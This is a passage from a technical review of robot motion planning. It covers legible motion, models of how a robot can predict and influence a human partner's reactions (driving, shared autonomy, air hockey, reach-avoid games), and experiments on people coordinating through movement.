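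Exaggerating a movement can also conflict with keeping a distance from obstacles. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's simulations, the legible path passed much closer to an obstacle than an onlooker would expect, because that route showed which of the two goals the robot was heading for. If the obstacle were a person, the clearer signal would not justify passing so close.

### How far to exaggerate

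In the formula, the cost of the movement so far is the same whichever goal the robot is heading for, so it cancels out when the observer's beliefs are rescaled to add up to one. The modelled observer therefore never penalises the robot for taking a strange route. If swinging wider makes the true goal more likely than the alternative, the robot can keep raising its score by swinging wider still. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that this happens with two goals and a cost based on squared speed, where the path can become arbitrarily unpredictable.

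A real onlooker would eventually conclude that the robot was broken or was going somewhere else. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) addressed this with a "trust region", which limits how inefficient the whole path can be. Within that limit, the planner makes the path as legible as it can.

To choose the cap, the researchers showed 320 people videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals, using the direct path and six paths with increasingly loose caps. Viewers stopped the video once they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct answers scored higher. Scores rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off. The researchers had expected scores to fall at the loosest cap, 320, but most viewers of that path stopped the video almost immediately, so the researchers learned little from their answers about the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, 90 people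 watched the first half of a path before answering. They were more confident with a cap of 40 than with 320, and more inclined with 320 to believe the dot was going to neither goal.

That result supports having a cap, but a robot designer can't copy the number 40, because it applies to only one layout and one measure of cost. The right measure is also uncertain. In another experiment, with 432 people, Dragan and Srinivasa compared a direct and a bent path for a dot, a human arm and a two-armed robot called HERB. The bent path made the goal easier to guess, with an average score of 6.75 against 5.73 for the direct path. People found the direct path closer than the bent one to what they had expected from the dot and the human arm, but not from HERB.

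The researchers asked five other people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One expected the robot to swing wide so that its large hand wouldn't knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A robot can't depart from people's expectations by a chosen amount without an accurate model of those expectations, and this may be why the measured effects in that experiment were small.

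### Inattentive observers

Goyal and colleagues use a version of the observer formula that allows for distraction:

P(intention | movement) = exp(−C/λ) ÷ the sum of exp(−C/λ) over all intentions,

where C is the cost of the movement for someone with that intention, and λ (lambda) stands for the observer's inattention. They built it into the controller of a robot that met people in a hallway.

Suppose a cyclist's swerve to the left takes 1 unit of effort if they mean to pass on the left, and 3 if they mean to pass on the right and will have to come back. An attentive pedestrian with λ = 1 assigns "left" a probability of exp(−1)/(exp(−1) + exp(−3)) = 0.88. For a distracted pedestrian with λ = 4, the probability is exp(−0.25)/(exp(−0.25) + exp(−0.75)) = 0.62. As λ grows without limit, the probability approaches 0.5, the same as if the pedestrian had not seen the swerve. As λ approaches zero,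 the pedestrian becomes certain of whichever intention makes the movement take the least effort. That intention may not be the true one, so a swerve can mislead even a pedestrian who is paying close attention.

The formula treats both sides as equally likely beforehand. On many paths they aren't, because people have a habit of keeping to one side. If one multiplies each term by a prior probability, as in the original model, habit and inattention turn out to make a bad combination:

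| Pedestrian's inattention | Belief in "left", no prior expectation | Belief in "left", 80% sure of "right" beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| λ = 4 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| λ without limit | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In the right-hand column, the same swerve changes an attentive pedestrian's mind but leaves a distracted one still expecting the cyclist on the right.

How firmly a movement convinces a pedestrian depends only on the difference between the costs, divided by λ. To convince the distracted pedestrian as firmly as the attentive one, the cyclist would need a movement with a cost difference of 8 instead of 2, and there may be no such movement on a narrow path.

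A single number is also a crude description of distraction, because it represents someone who sees the whole movement dimly. A pedestrian reading a message may see nothing for two seconds, then look up and see everything clearly. This pedestrian has missed the start of the movement, where the legibility score puts most of its weight. The cyclist would do better to repeat the signal or keep to the same line than to swerve more sharply at the start.

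### When a signal is worth its cost

Making a movement legible has drawbacks, and *Human Sensorimotor Communication* (Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo, 2013) offers a theory of when people should do it anyway. Its examples come from joint action, in which people coordinate their movements to do something together. In each example, the same movement performs the task and signals the person's intention. A volleyball player may exaggerate a pass to show a teammate where the ball is going. Someone carrying a table with another person may push it a little towards the spot where they want to put it down.

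The theory assumes that partners care about the result of the joint task and not only about their own part. Someone deciding whether to signal weighs the effort of an awkward movement against how much it would improve the partner's chance of recognising the action. The effort grows as the signalling movement departs further from the ordinary one. The benefit depends on how unsure the partner is, and it disappears once the partner knows what the action is.

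In the head-on meeting described earlier, each person loses 3 points if they choose conflicting sides. Suppose swerving takes half a point of effort from the cyclist, and the pedestrian picks the correct side with the probability they assign to it. An undecided pedestrian picks wrongly half the time, so the cyclist loses 1.5 points on average. After the swerve, an attentive pedestrian picks wrongly 12% of the time, and the average loss drops to 0.36. The swerve saves 1.14 points, well above the half point of effort. With the distracted pedestrian it saves only 0.37, so a selfish cyclist shouldn't swerve. For a cyclist who also counts the pedestrian's losses, the saving is 0.74, so swerving is worthwhile. If the pedestrian is already 95% sure of the correct side, even a perfect signal would save the two of them only 0.3 points, and neither kind of cyclist should swerve.

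Pezzulo and colleagues work out the form of a signal by describing each action as a range of typical movements. A signalling movement is typical of the intended action and untypical of the alternatives. Their simulated signallers exaggerated their movements most near the beginning, where the ordinary movements for different actions overlapped, and returned to the ordinary path towards the end. A simulated observer recognised these movements sooner than ordinary ones. The model could also reproduce recorded movements of people who had to show a partner where to grasp an object, most closely when the amount of signalling changed during the reach.

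A signal has to suit the alternatives the partner is considering. Signalling a reach to the left takes a larger and longer deviation when the partner is unsure between left and centre than between left and right. Someone who misjudges which alternatives the partner is considering may stop signalling too soon.

The theory's cost function measures only deviation, without modelling muscles or joints, and the theory doesn't explain how the signaller reads the partner's progress from moment to moment. Exaggeration can also spoil the action itself. Pezzulo and colleagues mention footballers who try so hard to disguise a penalty kick that they miss the goal, and a cyclist who exaggerates a swerve too much may ride off the road.

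### Agreeing by watching each other

In the cases so far, one side has known what it wants and the other has watched, but often neither side has chosen a goal yet. In *Interactive Inference*, Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022) simulate two agents who have to settle on a common goal without speaking. They start on opposite sides of a small maze that contains a red and a blue button, and succeed if they end up at the same button.

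Each agent assigns probabilities to what the pair is doing: both going to the red button, both going to the blue one, or splitting up in one of two ways. On every turn it sees where the other agent is, revises these probabilities, plans a route and takes a step. An agent that sees the other approach the red button becomes more confident that red is the joint goal, and so more likely to go there itself. When it moves towards red, the other agent sees this and becomes more confident too.

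In the version without a leader, both agents started by giving red and blue equal odds. Their early attempts often failed because two undecided agents could pick different buttons. Over 100 runs, their beliefs first drifted apart as each agent took up its own guess, then came together, and from then on the agents almost always succeeded. The researchers occasionally reset one agent's belief to the other colour, and the pair then failed for one or a few trials before agreeing again. Agents with weak beliefs tended to follow each other, while those with strong beliefs kept to their own colour.

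The agents also learned after each trial whether they had succeeded, so they might have reached agreement by trial and error. To check, the researchers reran the simulation with agents that couldn't infer anything about the goal from each other's positions. These agents kept switching between red and blue, and their success rate was far lower.

In the version with a leader, one agent knows the correct colour. It can reach the button in three moves through a central corridor, but this route doesn't reveal the colour until the last move. A route around the edge takes five moves, but from the start it makes sense for only one colour. The leader mostly took the long route in the first five trials. By about the tenth, when the follower had become fairly sure of the goal, the leader was more likely to take the short route.

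This behaviour comes from active inference, a theory in which an agent scores each plan by how well the expected outcomes match its preferences and how much uncertainty the plan would remove. When Maisto and colleagues deleted the uncertainty part of the score, the leader chose the long route less often and the pair took longer to become successful.

Maisto and colleagues regard it as an advantage that the leader signals without being specifically instructed to. This is partly justified, but they did build in the feature that makes it possible. The leader is uncertain about what the *pair* will do, so the follower's doubt automatically adds to the leader's. The two agents also want the same thing. A cyclist and a pedestrian who both want to go first through the bollards have no such joint goal to discover, and Maisto and colleagues leave competitive and mixed situations to future work.

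### Planning over another agent's belief

*Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations* (Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues, 2024) studies games with mixed motives, also called general-sum games. One player knows everyone's aims. The others don't know that player's aim, so they estimate it from the player's actions and respond sensibly to their current estimate.

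An ordinary planner keeps track of the physical state, meaning positions and speeds. Li and colleagues have the informed player keep track of the others' estimates as well, and predict how each possible action would change both. The player then minimises

total cost = ρ₁ × task cost + ρ₂ × belief error,

added up over time, where the belief error is the gap between the others' estimates and the truth. The weights ρ₁ and ρ₂ (rho) determine how much the player cares about getting the job done and about being understood.

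The uncertain player learns from surprises. It works out what the informed player would do if the current estimate were right, compares this with what the informed player actually does, and adjusts the estimate to shrink the difference:

new estimate = old estimate − α × gradient of ½(observed action − expected action)²,

where α (alpha) is the size of the adjustment and the gradient is the slope with respect to the estimate.

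Suppose a cyclist wants to pass 80 centimetres to the left of the pedestrian's line, and the pedestrian at first expects no sideways movement. Ignoring everything else that affects steering, let the cyclist normally steer one unit for each centimetre of intended clearance, and let α be 0.5. The cyclist steers 80 units where the pedestrian expected 0, so the pedestrian's estimate of the intended clearance rises to 40 centimetres. It then rises to 60 and 70 over the next two steps, with the error halving each time. If the cyclist instead steers 160 units at the first step, the estimate reaches 80 immediately, and the cyclist can go back to steering normally.

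Exaggerated steering works because the pedestrian mistakes it for ordinary steering. A pedestrian who knew that cyclists exaggerate would discount the exaggeration. The model does not account for such a pedestrian, or for one who suspects a bluff.

Li and colleagues prove that the informed player can make the error shrink by at least a fixed proportion at every step, which is exponential convergence. The proof covers games in which the physics is linear and the costs are quadratic. It also assumes that the informed player's ordinary action is a linear function of the state and the intention, that every part of the intention affects the action, and that α is small enough for the estimate not to overshoot and diverge. The assumption about every part of the intention is quite demanding. For example, a cyclist's speed alone can't reveal both which side they will take and how much of a hurry they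 are in.

The proof shows only that an observant partner will learn from normal behaviour, given enough steps, because the policy it uses to teach the other player is the ordinary one, as in the sequence 40, 60, 70. The evidence that deliberate signalling speeds up this learning comes from the tests.

In one task, which the researchers also ran on hardware, two robot arms had to lift a pot by opposite handles. The second arm had no information about which handle the first would take, and its initial estimate was that the first would head for the middle. When the first arm put even a small weight on the error in that estimate, the second arm learned faster than when the first ignored how its actions affected the estimate. With larger weights, the first arm visibly exaggerated its reach. In a simulated lunar landing, a pilot changed the landing site from position 25 to position 50 partway down,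 without having planned to. The autopilot's estimate followed the change faster than in the comparison game, and the pilot's policy didn't need recalculating.

The other two tests set ρ₂ to zero, so the informed player cared only about the task. In a simulation of three vehicles, a driver who knew the target lane still did better by taking account of what two autonomous cars were learning. The furniture test shows most clearly when such a player will signal. A simulated person and a robot carry a table angled at about 35 degrees, and the robot believes that the person wants it at about 6 degrees. If the person really wants 63 degrees, the robot's mistake hinders the task badly, and the person acts to correct it. If the person wants 17 degrees, the table is already fairly close, so the person turns it and leaves the robot mistaken for longer than in the comparison game, but the table still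 reaches the right angle sooner.

A player of this kind shares information when that helps, but it could also withhold or distort it. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an informed player with ρ₂ = 0 can do strictly better than if everyone knew its aim for certain. They present this as a benefit of demonstrating intent strategically. But the extra gain can only come from moving the others' beliefs away from the truth, because in the game used for comparison those beliefs are already correct, and the informed player already responds as well as it can to how the others act on them. At the bollards, for example, a cyclist might mislead the pedestrian by acting more hurried than they are.

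This method also requires the robot to know what the other side believes at the outset and how it learns. Li and colleagues suggest replanning at each step to limit the damage when these assumptions are wrong. Their tests used simulated people who followed the assumed learning rule, but real pedestrians may not.

### Showing what a robot believes about its user

Sometimes a robot needs to show whether it has understood a person's intention. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses which object they want and helps to reach it. If a cup and a box of tissues lie in nearly the same direction, efficient help looks the same for both, so the person can't tell whether the robot has guessed correctly and therefore keeps hold of the joystick.

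Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, have the robot choose movements that make its guess visible. Calculating the legibility of a whole path is no use here, because the user may change direction at any moment, so they score each small movement separately:

clarity = log P(movement | guessed goal) − log P(movement | best-fitting other goal).

A score of zero means the movement would suit another goal just as well. At each step, the robot picks the movement that best combines clarity and closeness to the guessed goal. It also takes more control from the user as it grows more confident and gets nearer to the object, and takes over completely if the user lets go of the joystick.

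Twenty people tried this in a simple computer simulation with two goals close together. The program paused halfway, and participants said which goal they thought the robot had inferred. With ordinary assistance, they answered correctly in 54% of trials, barely better than guessing. With a moderate weight on clarity, they were correct in 96%, and with a high weight, 99%. However, some participants found the high setting too pushy and preferred the moderate one.

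In a second study, 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick effort by 27% but increased the average reach time from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. For people with motor impairments, the users Liu and colleagues have in mind, the reduced effort may matter more than the extra second.

The trade-off could be very different when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion should then expose the mistake early, which is one of the main reasons to want it. But the robot also gains more control over the arm when it is confident, so the user would see the error sooner and have a harder time correcting it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this danger but did not test it.

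## Models and simulations of planning through the partner's reaction

Legible motion makes a robot easier to predict. To steer someone, the robot has to do the predicting itself. In the two-step problem described earlier, it assumed that the person would always give their best response. Many planners allow for some doubt about the reply:

robot's choice = the action a that maximises the sum, over all replies h, of P(h | a) × R(a, h),

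where R is the robot's reward and P(h | a) is the partner model's probability of reply h after action a. The optimisation is nested when the model has to solve the person's own decision problem for every a that the robot considers.

*Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) contrasts this with a simpler method, "predict then plan". The robot forecasts what the person will do, then holds the forecast fixed while it chooses its own action. In effect, it uses P(h) instead of P(h | a).

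Suppose a delivery robot and a pedestrian reach the bollards together. Waiting costs the robot 2. Nudging forward costs 0.5 if the pedestrian yields and 4 if they don't. Pedestrians yield 80% of the time after a nudge and 10% of the time otherwise. A predict-then-plan robot treats the 10% as a fact about pedestrians and calculates

expected cost of nudging = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.65,

so it waits. A robot that counts its own effect calculates

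expected cost of nudging = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2,

so it nudges. The break-even point is where 0.5p + 4(1 − p) = 2, which gives p = 0.57. Nudging is better whenever the probability of yielding after a nudge is higher than that.

The waiting robot will never discover its mistake, because it never nudges pedestrians and they keep yielding 10% of the time, as it forecast. The nudging robot relies on the 80% figure being right. If some pedestrians never yield and the rest yield to 80% of nudges, nudging stops being worthwhile once those who never yield make up more than 29% of the total.

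### Partners who maximise a reward

One way to get P(h | a) is to assume that the person has their own reward and work out which reply would maximise it. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*, describe how this idea developed in research on driving. Sadigh and colleagues (2016) modelled driving as a leader-follower game, with the car planning first and the human driver replying (this report covers their studies with real drivers later). Fisac and colleagues (2019) looked further ahead by finding a Nash equilibrium over broad manoeuvres and then calculating the detailed movements. Schwarting and colleagues (2019) also used Nash equilibria, and made the human driver's costs depend on a personality parameter that the car estimated as it drove.

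A leader-follower model settles in advance who adapts to whom. A Nash equilibrium doesn't, but there may be several of them, as at the bollards, and a robot that picks a different one from the person will collide or stall. Bansal and colleagues designed a planner to choose between them. In their task, two simulated arms share a tabletop and each has to move its own block. The planner samples seven routes for each arm, adds the option of staying still, and simulates all 64 combinations. The cost to each arm is the time it takes, or infinity if they collide. The planner finds the equilibria, discards any that are worse for both arms than another, and scores the rest:

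P(equilibrium) ∝ P(equilibrium | social norm) × P(equilibrium | person's behaviour so far).

The norm favours whichever equilibrium lets someone finish soonest, so the arm with the shortest clear path tends to go first. The other factor measures whether this particular person has been acting as if they expect to go first.

Suppose the cyclist could get through the bollards in 3 seconds and the pedestrian in 5. If the norm's weight falls exponentially with each second, "cyclist first" starts with a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2)) = 0.88. If the pedestrian then strides ahead, and this is ten times as likely under the "pedestrian first" equilibrium as under "cyclist first", the probability of "pedestrian first" rises from 0.12 to 0.58, and the cyclist should give way.

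Bansal and colleagues ran 30 trials with a simulated person whose behaviour was randomly defensive, selfish or norm-following. Their planner was about as fast as one that always picked the best equilibrium for itself, and it triggered far fewer safety stops, in which the simulator halted both arms to prevent a collision. Only a defensive planner, which assumed that the person wanted to obstruct it, triggered fewer stops, but it was the slowest.

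### Strategies learned from repeated encounters

The person's reward is often unknown, but a robot that meets the same partner many times can instead learn how the partner's behaviour changes after each encounter. Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) proposed a method for this, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*. LILI assumes that the partner keeps to one hidden strategy during an encounter and may switch before the next, depending on what the robot did. For example, a pedestrian who successfully pushed in front of the robot yesterday may do so again today.

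The robot observes only its own situation, actions and rewards. A neural network called an encoder compresses the record of the last encounter into eight numbers that represent the partner's next strategy. A second network, the decoder, uses these numbers to predict where the robot's actions will lead in the next encounter and what rewards they will bring. Training adjusts both networks until the predictions are accurate. The eight numbers then capture whatever about the partner matters to the robot, without anyone having to list the possible strategies.

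The robot also learns a policy by trial and error, using the eight numbers as an input. The policy maximises

total reward = Σ γⁱ × (reward in encounter i),

where γ (gamma) is a number below 1 that makes later encounters count for less. Because the sum covers many encounters, the robot can accept a worse result now if it makes the partner easier to deal with later.

In one simulation of LILI, a robot chases an invisible target on a circle. The target moves one step clockwise if the robot finishes an encounter inside the circle, and one step counterclockwise if it finishes outside. A short-sighted version of LILI learned to predict the target's position and went straight to it every time. The full version stopped short or overshot to keep the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point. It earned more reward even though it missed the target slightly.

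Xie and colleagues also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from the spot of the blocker's last block. A blocker that moved at random stopped 18% of shots, one trained without any model of strategies stopped 44%, and LILI stopped 91%. The blocker got a bonus for blocks on the left. LILI drew 41% of shots to that side, while the short-sighted version drew shots evenly to the left, middle and right. Since the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row, no blocker could have drawn much more than half of the shots to the left.

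Tracking a partner who keeps changing is hard, so Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, gave the robot a reason to stop the changes. Their method, SILI, adds a penalty for any difference between the partner's successive strategies:

total reward = (1 − β) × task reward − β × change in the partner's strategy,

where β (beta) sets how much stability matters. In a simulated driving task, a fast car repeatedly overtakes a slow one before a hazard in the middle lane. If the fast car moves left early enough, the slow driver moves right the next time, on the understanding that faster cars pass on the left. Otherwise the slow driver tries to cut in wherever the fast car last passed. SILI established the convention, and it was the only method tested that learned to avoid all collisions.

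In another task, a robot had to use a speaker's messages to find a goal, and the speaker kept changing the code unless the robot passed close by. SILI learned to detour past the speaker. It outperformed even a robot that could see which code was in use, because that robot still had to learn what each code meant.

A stable partner isn't necessarily good for the robot. At the bollards, a robot that always yields will meet pedestrians who always go, which is stable but loses the robot 2 points each time. If it could instead get pedestrians to alternate between going and yielding, and always did the opposite itself, it would lose only 1 point on average. But if each switch counts as one unit of change, its total reward for alternating would be −1 whatever the value of β, against −2(1 − β) for always yielding. When β is above one half, always yielding therefore gives the higher total reward, even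 though the robot loses more points at the bollards. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the general point, noting that stabilising is harmless in the long run if some stable strategy is at least as good for the robot as every other strategy.

LILI and SILI both assume that the partner always changes strategy by the same rule. *RILI* (2022) drops this assumption for robots that meet a series of partners who adapt differently. The robot uses a history of encounters, and a variant of the method transfers what the robot has learned to a new partner. The tests used simulated partners in three environments. Later models also let one person's way of responding change over time.

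### Acting to find out what someone wants

A robot can also influence a person in order to learn about them. Suppose half of all pedestrians yield to 80% of nudges and the other half never yield. If the robot can't tell them apart, it expects a nudge to work 40% of the time and cost 2.6 on average, so it waits instead, at a cost of 2. But if edging forward early, from a safe distance, reveals which kind it faces, the robot can nudge the first kind, at a cost of 1.2, and wait for the second, at a cost of 2. The average cost is then 1.6, so the early move is worth making if it costs less than the 0.4 it saves.

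In a separate paper from 2016, Sadigh and colleagues had a car take actions of this kind to find out whether another driver was paying attention. Their method favours actions that should reduce the car's uncertainty the most. Ghose and colleagues instead score each situation s by how differently people with different goals would act in it:

disagreement(s) = the sum, over all pairs of goals i and j, of D(πᵢ(s), πⱼ(s)),

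where πᵢ(s) gives the probabilities of the person's next actions if their goal is i, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the score exceeds a threshold, the situation is a critical decision point.

A pedestrian 20 metres from the bollards might keep walking with probability 0.95 if they mean to go first and 0.90 if they mean to wait. If the disagreement D is measured as the difference between these probabilities, it is 0.05. A robot that sees the pedestrian keep walking raises its belief in "go first" only from 50% to 51%. At 3 metres, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.2. The disagreement is then 0.7, and the same observation raises the belief from 50% to 82%.

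In the cooking task, a simulated person and a robot take turns to make one of 30 dishes, and only the person knows which. The robot starts with jobs that suit many dishes, such as fetching water or a spoon. Once those are done, the person is left with more specific steps, which give the dish away. The recipes took 18.7 steps on average, and Ghose and colleagues counted how many unnecessary ones each method added:

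| Planner | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Ghose and colleagues' full method | 0.70 |
| Information gain, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | 7.02 |
| Disagreement measure without the history of past actions | 9.46 |
| Helping with the likeliest dish, without acting to reveal it | 11.0 |

The disagreement measure doesn't account for all of the improvement, because without the history it did worse than information gain. Performance also fell when Ghose and colleagues removed either the preference for generally useful jobs or the search for informative actions. The information-gain method was designed for driving, where a robot can usually gather information without doing something unhelpful. In a trial with a physical robot, the method led the robot to fetch a tomato for someone making a nut and chocolate parfait.

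Hide-and-seek requires a different approach because the hider doesn't want to be understood. The hider flees whenever the robot comes into view and later returns to its planned route. The robot therefore shows itself to drive the hider towards a decision point, moves out of sight, and watches which way the hider turns. In tests with physical robots, a robot using this strategy caught the hider in an average of 27 time steps, compared with 66 for one that explored at random and 51 for one that simply closed in.

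A researcher steered the hider along one of six routes already on the robot's list of possible strategies. Ghose and colleagues also assume that people make no mistakes and keep the same goal throughout. A pedestrian who hasn't yet decided whether to go first doesn't fit this model, and a robot that edges forward to find out their intention may cause them to decide.

### Persuading a driver to yield

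The planner developed by He and colleagues is designed to change a human driver's intention instead of discovering it. An autonomous car and a human driver approach a junction where whoever arrives first has priority. In the model, a driver in the "leader" role expects the other to yield and goes ahead. A "follower" chooses the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which usually means yielding. The human driver watches the car, judges which role it is playing, and switches to the opposite role with a probability that represents the driver's willingness to adapt.

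The car looks five seconds ahead. It considers the driver's two possible roles now and the two possible roles after the driver has seen how the car moves, which gives four possible futures. It rules out any of its eleven speed profiles that has less than a 98% probability of keeping the car and driver 7.5 metres apart, then picks the one with the best average result. The car may choose a profile that looks assertive at first because it makes the driver more likely to become a follower.

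He and colleagues simulated 1,000 approaches in each condition. When the driver started as a leader, a car that used the basic leader-follower model never went first, while one that used the persuasive planner went first 87.8% of the time. But the car with the basic model started in the follower role, so this comparison doesn't show how an ordinary planner would have done.

How well the car judged the driver's willingness to switch made a striking difference:

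| Driver's real probability of switching | Probability assumed by the car | Car goes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0% |

The car stopped trying to get the driver to switch once it assigned a 5% chance to the driver refusing. He and colleagues attribute this to the safety rule, which allows a risk of at most 2%. The planner therefore tries to persuade a driver only when it is almost certain to succeed, and no one could be that certain about a stranger.

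The car's overconfidence had surprisingly little effect. Even when drivers were much less willing to switch than it assumed, the car usually went first, and there were no collisions. This may be because the simulated drivers could keep reconsidering. A simulated driver with a 30% chance of switching at each opportunity has an 83% chance of having switched after five. A real driver who has refused once may be more determined to refuse again.

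### Influence with a safe fallback

*Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) describes a robot that influences people only while it still has a safe way out. By the stopping-distance formula used earlier, a delivery robot rolling towards the bollards at 1 metre per second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, needs about 30 centimetres to stop. It can safely test whether the pedestrian will yield until it is that distance from their path, after which its safety depends on the pedestrian.

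A reach-avoid game generalises this calculation. The robot tries to reach a target without entering a failure state such as a collision, while an opponent tries to prevent it. Let g(x) be positive in a failure state and l(x) be zero or less at the target. The value of a state x is

V(x) = max{ g(x), min[ l(x), min over robot actions of (max over human actions of V(next state)) ] }.

The outer maximum makes V positive if a collision happens at any point. The minimum involving l(x) indicates whether the robot reaches its target. If V(x) is zero or less, the robot can reach the target safely, whatever the opponent does.

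This standard game is too pessimistic, because few people try to crash into robots. Pandya and colleagues' method, SLIDE, therefore restricts the opponent to actions that are reasonably likely under a prediction model, given what the robot plans to do next. A plan that makes the person likely to move away shrinks the range of actions the robot must guard against. The state x also includes the robot's current predictions about the person, so the robot can plan for how those predictions will change.

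They tested SLIDE in a simulation where a robot arm and a human arm reach for two mugs and two bottles. The robot had 15 seconds to reach any object. Each controller had 1,000 trials:

| Controller | Collisions | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Hand-tuned safety filter | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Reach-avoid, worst-case person | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
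| Reach-avoid, prediction ignores robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was about a quarter faster than the next best controller. The difference between its 19 collisions and the most cautious controller's 14 could be due to chance. If the difference is real, SLIDE had five more collisions over the 1,000 trials while saving about 700 seconds, or one for every 140 seconds saved. That would be far too many if the other arm belonged to a person.

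It is also unclear how much of the speed came from influence. On a scale where 20 means that the person might do anything physically possible, SLIDE's predictions narrowed the range to about 8, compared with 12.5 for predictions that ignored the robot's plan. But most of the narrowing happened while the simulated person kept the same goal. Around the moments when the person changed goals, the figures were much closer, at 12.8 for SLIDE and 13.7 for the predictions that ignored the robot's plan.

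Pandya and colleagues then tested SLIDE with a person who never changed goals, and it did about as well as before. With a person who always went for whichever object seemed to be the robot's goal, collisions doubled to 3.8%. The robot still reached an object in 96.2% of trials, partly because it could choose among four, whereas at the bollards there is only one gap. A robot that keeps a safe fallback also hasn't committed itself, so a pedestrian who realises this can keep walking.

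### Rewarding influence without a partner model

Jiang, Croft and Burke (2024), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, try to avoid modelling the partner altogether. They add a bonus to the robot's ordinary reward r:

new reward = r + φ × transfer entropy from the person's past actions to the robot's next action,

where φ (phi) sets the size of the bonus. To see how transfer entropy, the measure introduced earlier, works here, suppose a robot steps left or right equally often, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If it copies the person's last step 90% of the time, someone who knows that step has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, so the transfer entropy is 0.53 bits.

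The bonus rewards the robot for being influenced by the person, not for influencing them. Jiang and colleagues still expect it to change the person's behaviour indirectly, because a robot that responds consistently is easier to understand.

They tested the idea in a corridor game. Two players start at opposite ends, and each secretly wants either to meet the other or to pass by. The players cooperate if their goals match and compete if they don't. In simulations, cooperating players succeeded 63.5% of the time without the bonus, 77.0% when one player had it and 91.7% when both did. But a player with the bonus won only 36.6% of competitive rounds against one without it. In those rounds the bonus has the opposite effect to influence as Sagheb and colleagues define it, because it helps the other player and hurts the robot. Jiang and colleagues consider this a virtue, because they think a robot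 should give way when its goals conflict with a person's.

Twenty-six people then played with the trained programs on a screen. In both cooperation and competition, they did better with the program that had the bonus than with the others. Ten people also played by walking towards a physical robot. They cooperated much better with a robot that had the bonus than with one that was penalised for responding to them. In competition, however, they won somewhat more often against the penalised robot, the opposite of the on-screen result. Jiang and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is personal space, since some participants may have thought they had met the robot when the system recorded that they had passed it.

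The method also relies partly on a partner model. The programs learned by playing against a simulated opponent without the bonus, and the researchers chose this opponent to represent a typical person.

### What simulated partners leave out

A simulated partner can be influenced only in the ways its designer has programmed. In the simulations by He and colleagues, drivers switch roles by the same kind of rule that the car uses to predict them. Pandya and colleagues found no suitable large dataset of people reaching around each other, so they trained SLIDE's predictor on a simulated person who prefers a mug if the robot seems to be reaching for the same bottle. Results like these show that a planner can exploit a responsive partner, but not how many people would respond or whether any would resent being influenced.

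Simulated partners that are stubborn or adversarial make for a harder test, but real people introduce difficulties that nobody thought to simulate. Xie and colleagues had planned to test LILI's influence on human air hockey players, but found it too brittle. It had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which worked against a robot's precise shots but not against people's imperfect ones. They instead tested the short-sighted version against one expert, and it blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 for the robot without a model of strategies. The expert aimed away from the last block, as the robot striker had, so even this opponent followed the rule that the robot had trained on.

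Bansal and colleagues' adaptive planner had a similar problem when, after its success with simulated people, it was tested with six real people who controlled the other arm with a gamepad. It still finished much sooner than the defensive planner, but it now had more safety stops than either the defensive or the selfish one. Over repeated trials, stops became less frequent with the defensive and selfish planners, apparently because participants learned what to expect and kept out of the way. With the adaptive planner, stops increased at first and then levelled off. The researchers suspect that people find it harder to learn how a robot behaves when it keeps adjusting to them. But the robot could also act faster than the participants, which may have encouraged them to wait for the selfish one. The simulations could not have shown any effect of learning, because the simulated people didn't learn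 from one trial to the next.

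## Experiments on people coordinating with each other

People can often settle who goes first through a gap without speaking. To find out how, researchers give pairs of people tasks in which they can communicate only by moving. Evidence that people signal in these tasks doesn't prove that the signals help them, and a signal that helps two people with a shared aim may not help a cyclist and a pedestrian who both want to go first.

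### Classic games played with the arms

In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each choose whether to accuse the other. If neither does, both serve 3 years, and if both do, both serve 7. If only one does, the accuser goes free and the other serves 10. Each prisoner does better by accusing, whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to accuse, although both would prefer that neither did.

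*Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) turned the prisoner's dilemma into a task in which the penalty is physical effort instead of years in prison. Two people sat side by side, and each pushed a robotic handle forward to a target bar. They could touch the bar anywhere along its width, and one end stood for cooperating and the other for defecting. A simulated spring resisted each handle, and its stiffness depended on the sideways positions of both handles. The players couldn't see each other's hands, and nobody told them how the forces worked.

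Eight pairs each played 20 sets of 40 trials. They started at chance level, but over a set they drifted towards the equilibrium, and mutual cooperation fell below the 25% expected by chance. Eight other people played alone, with a handle in each hand, and mostly learned to cooperate. It seems that players can reach a game's equilibrium without reasoning about it, by repeatedly shifting towards whatever feels lighter.

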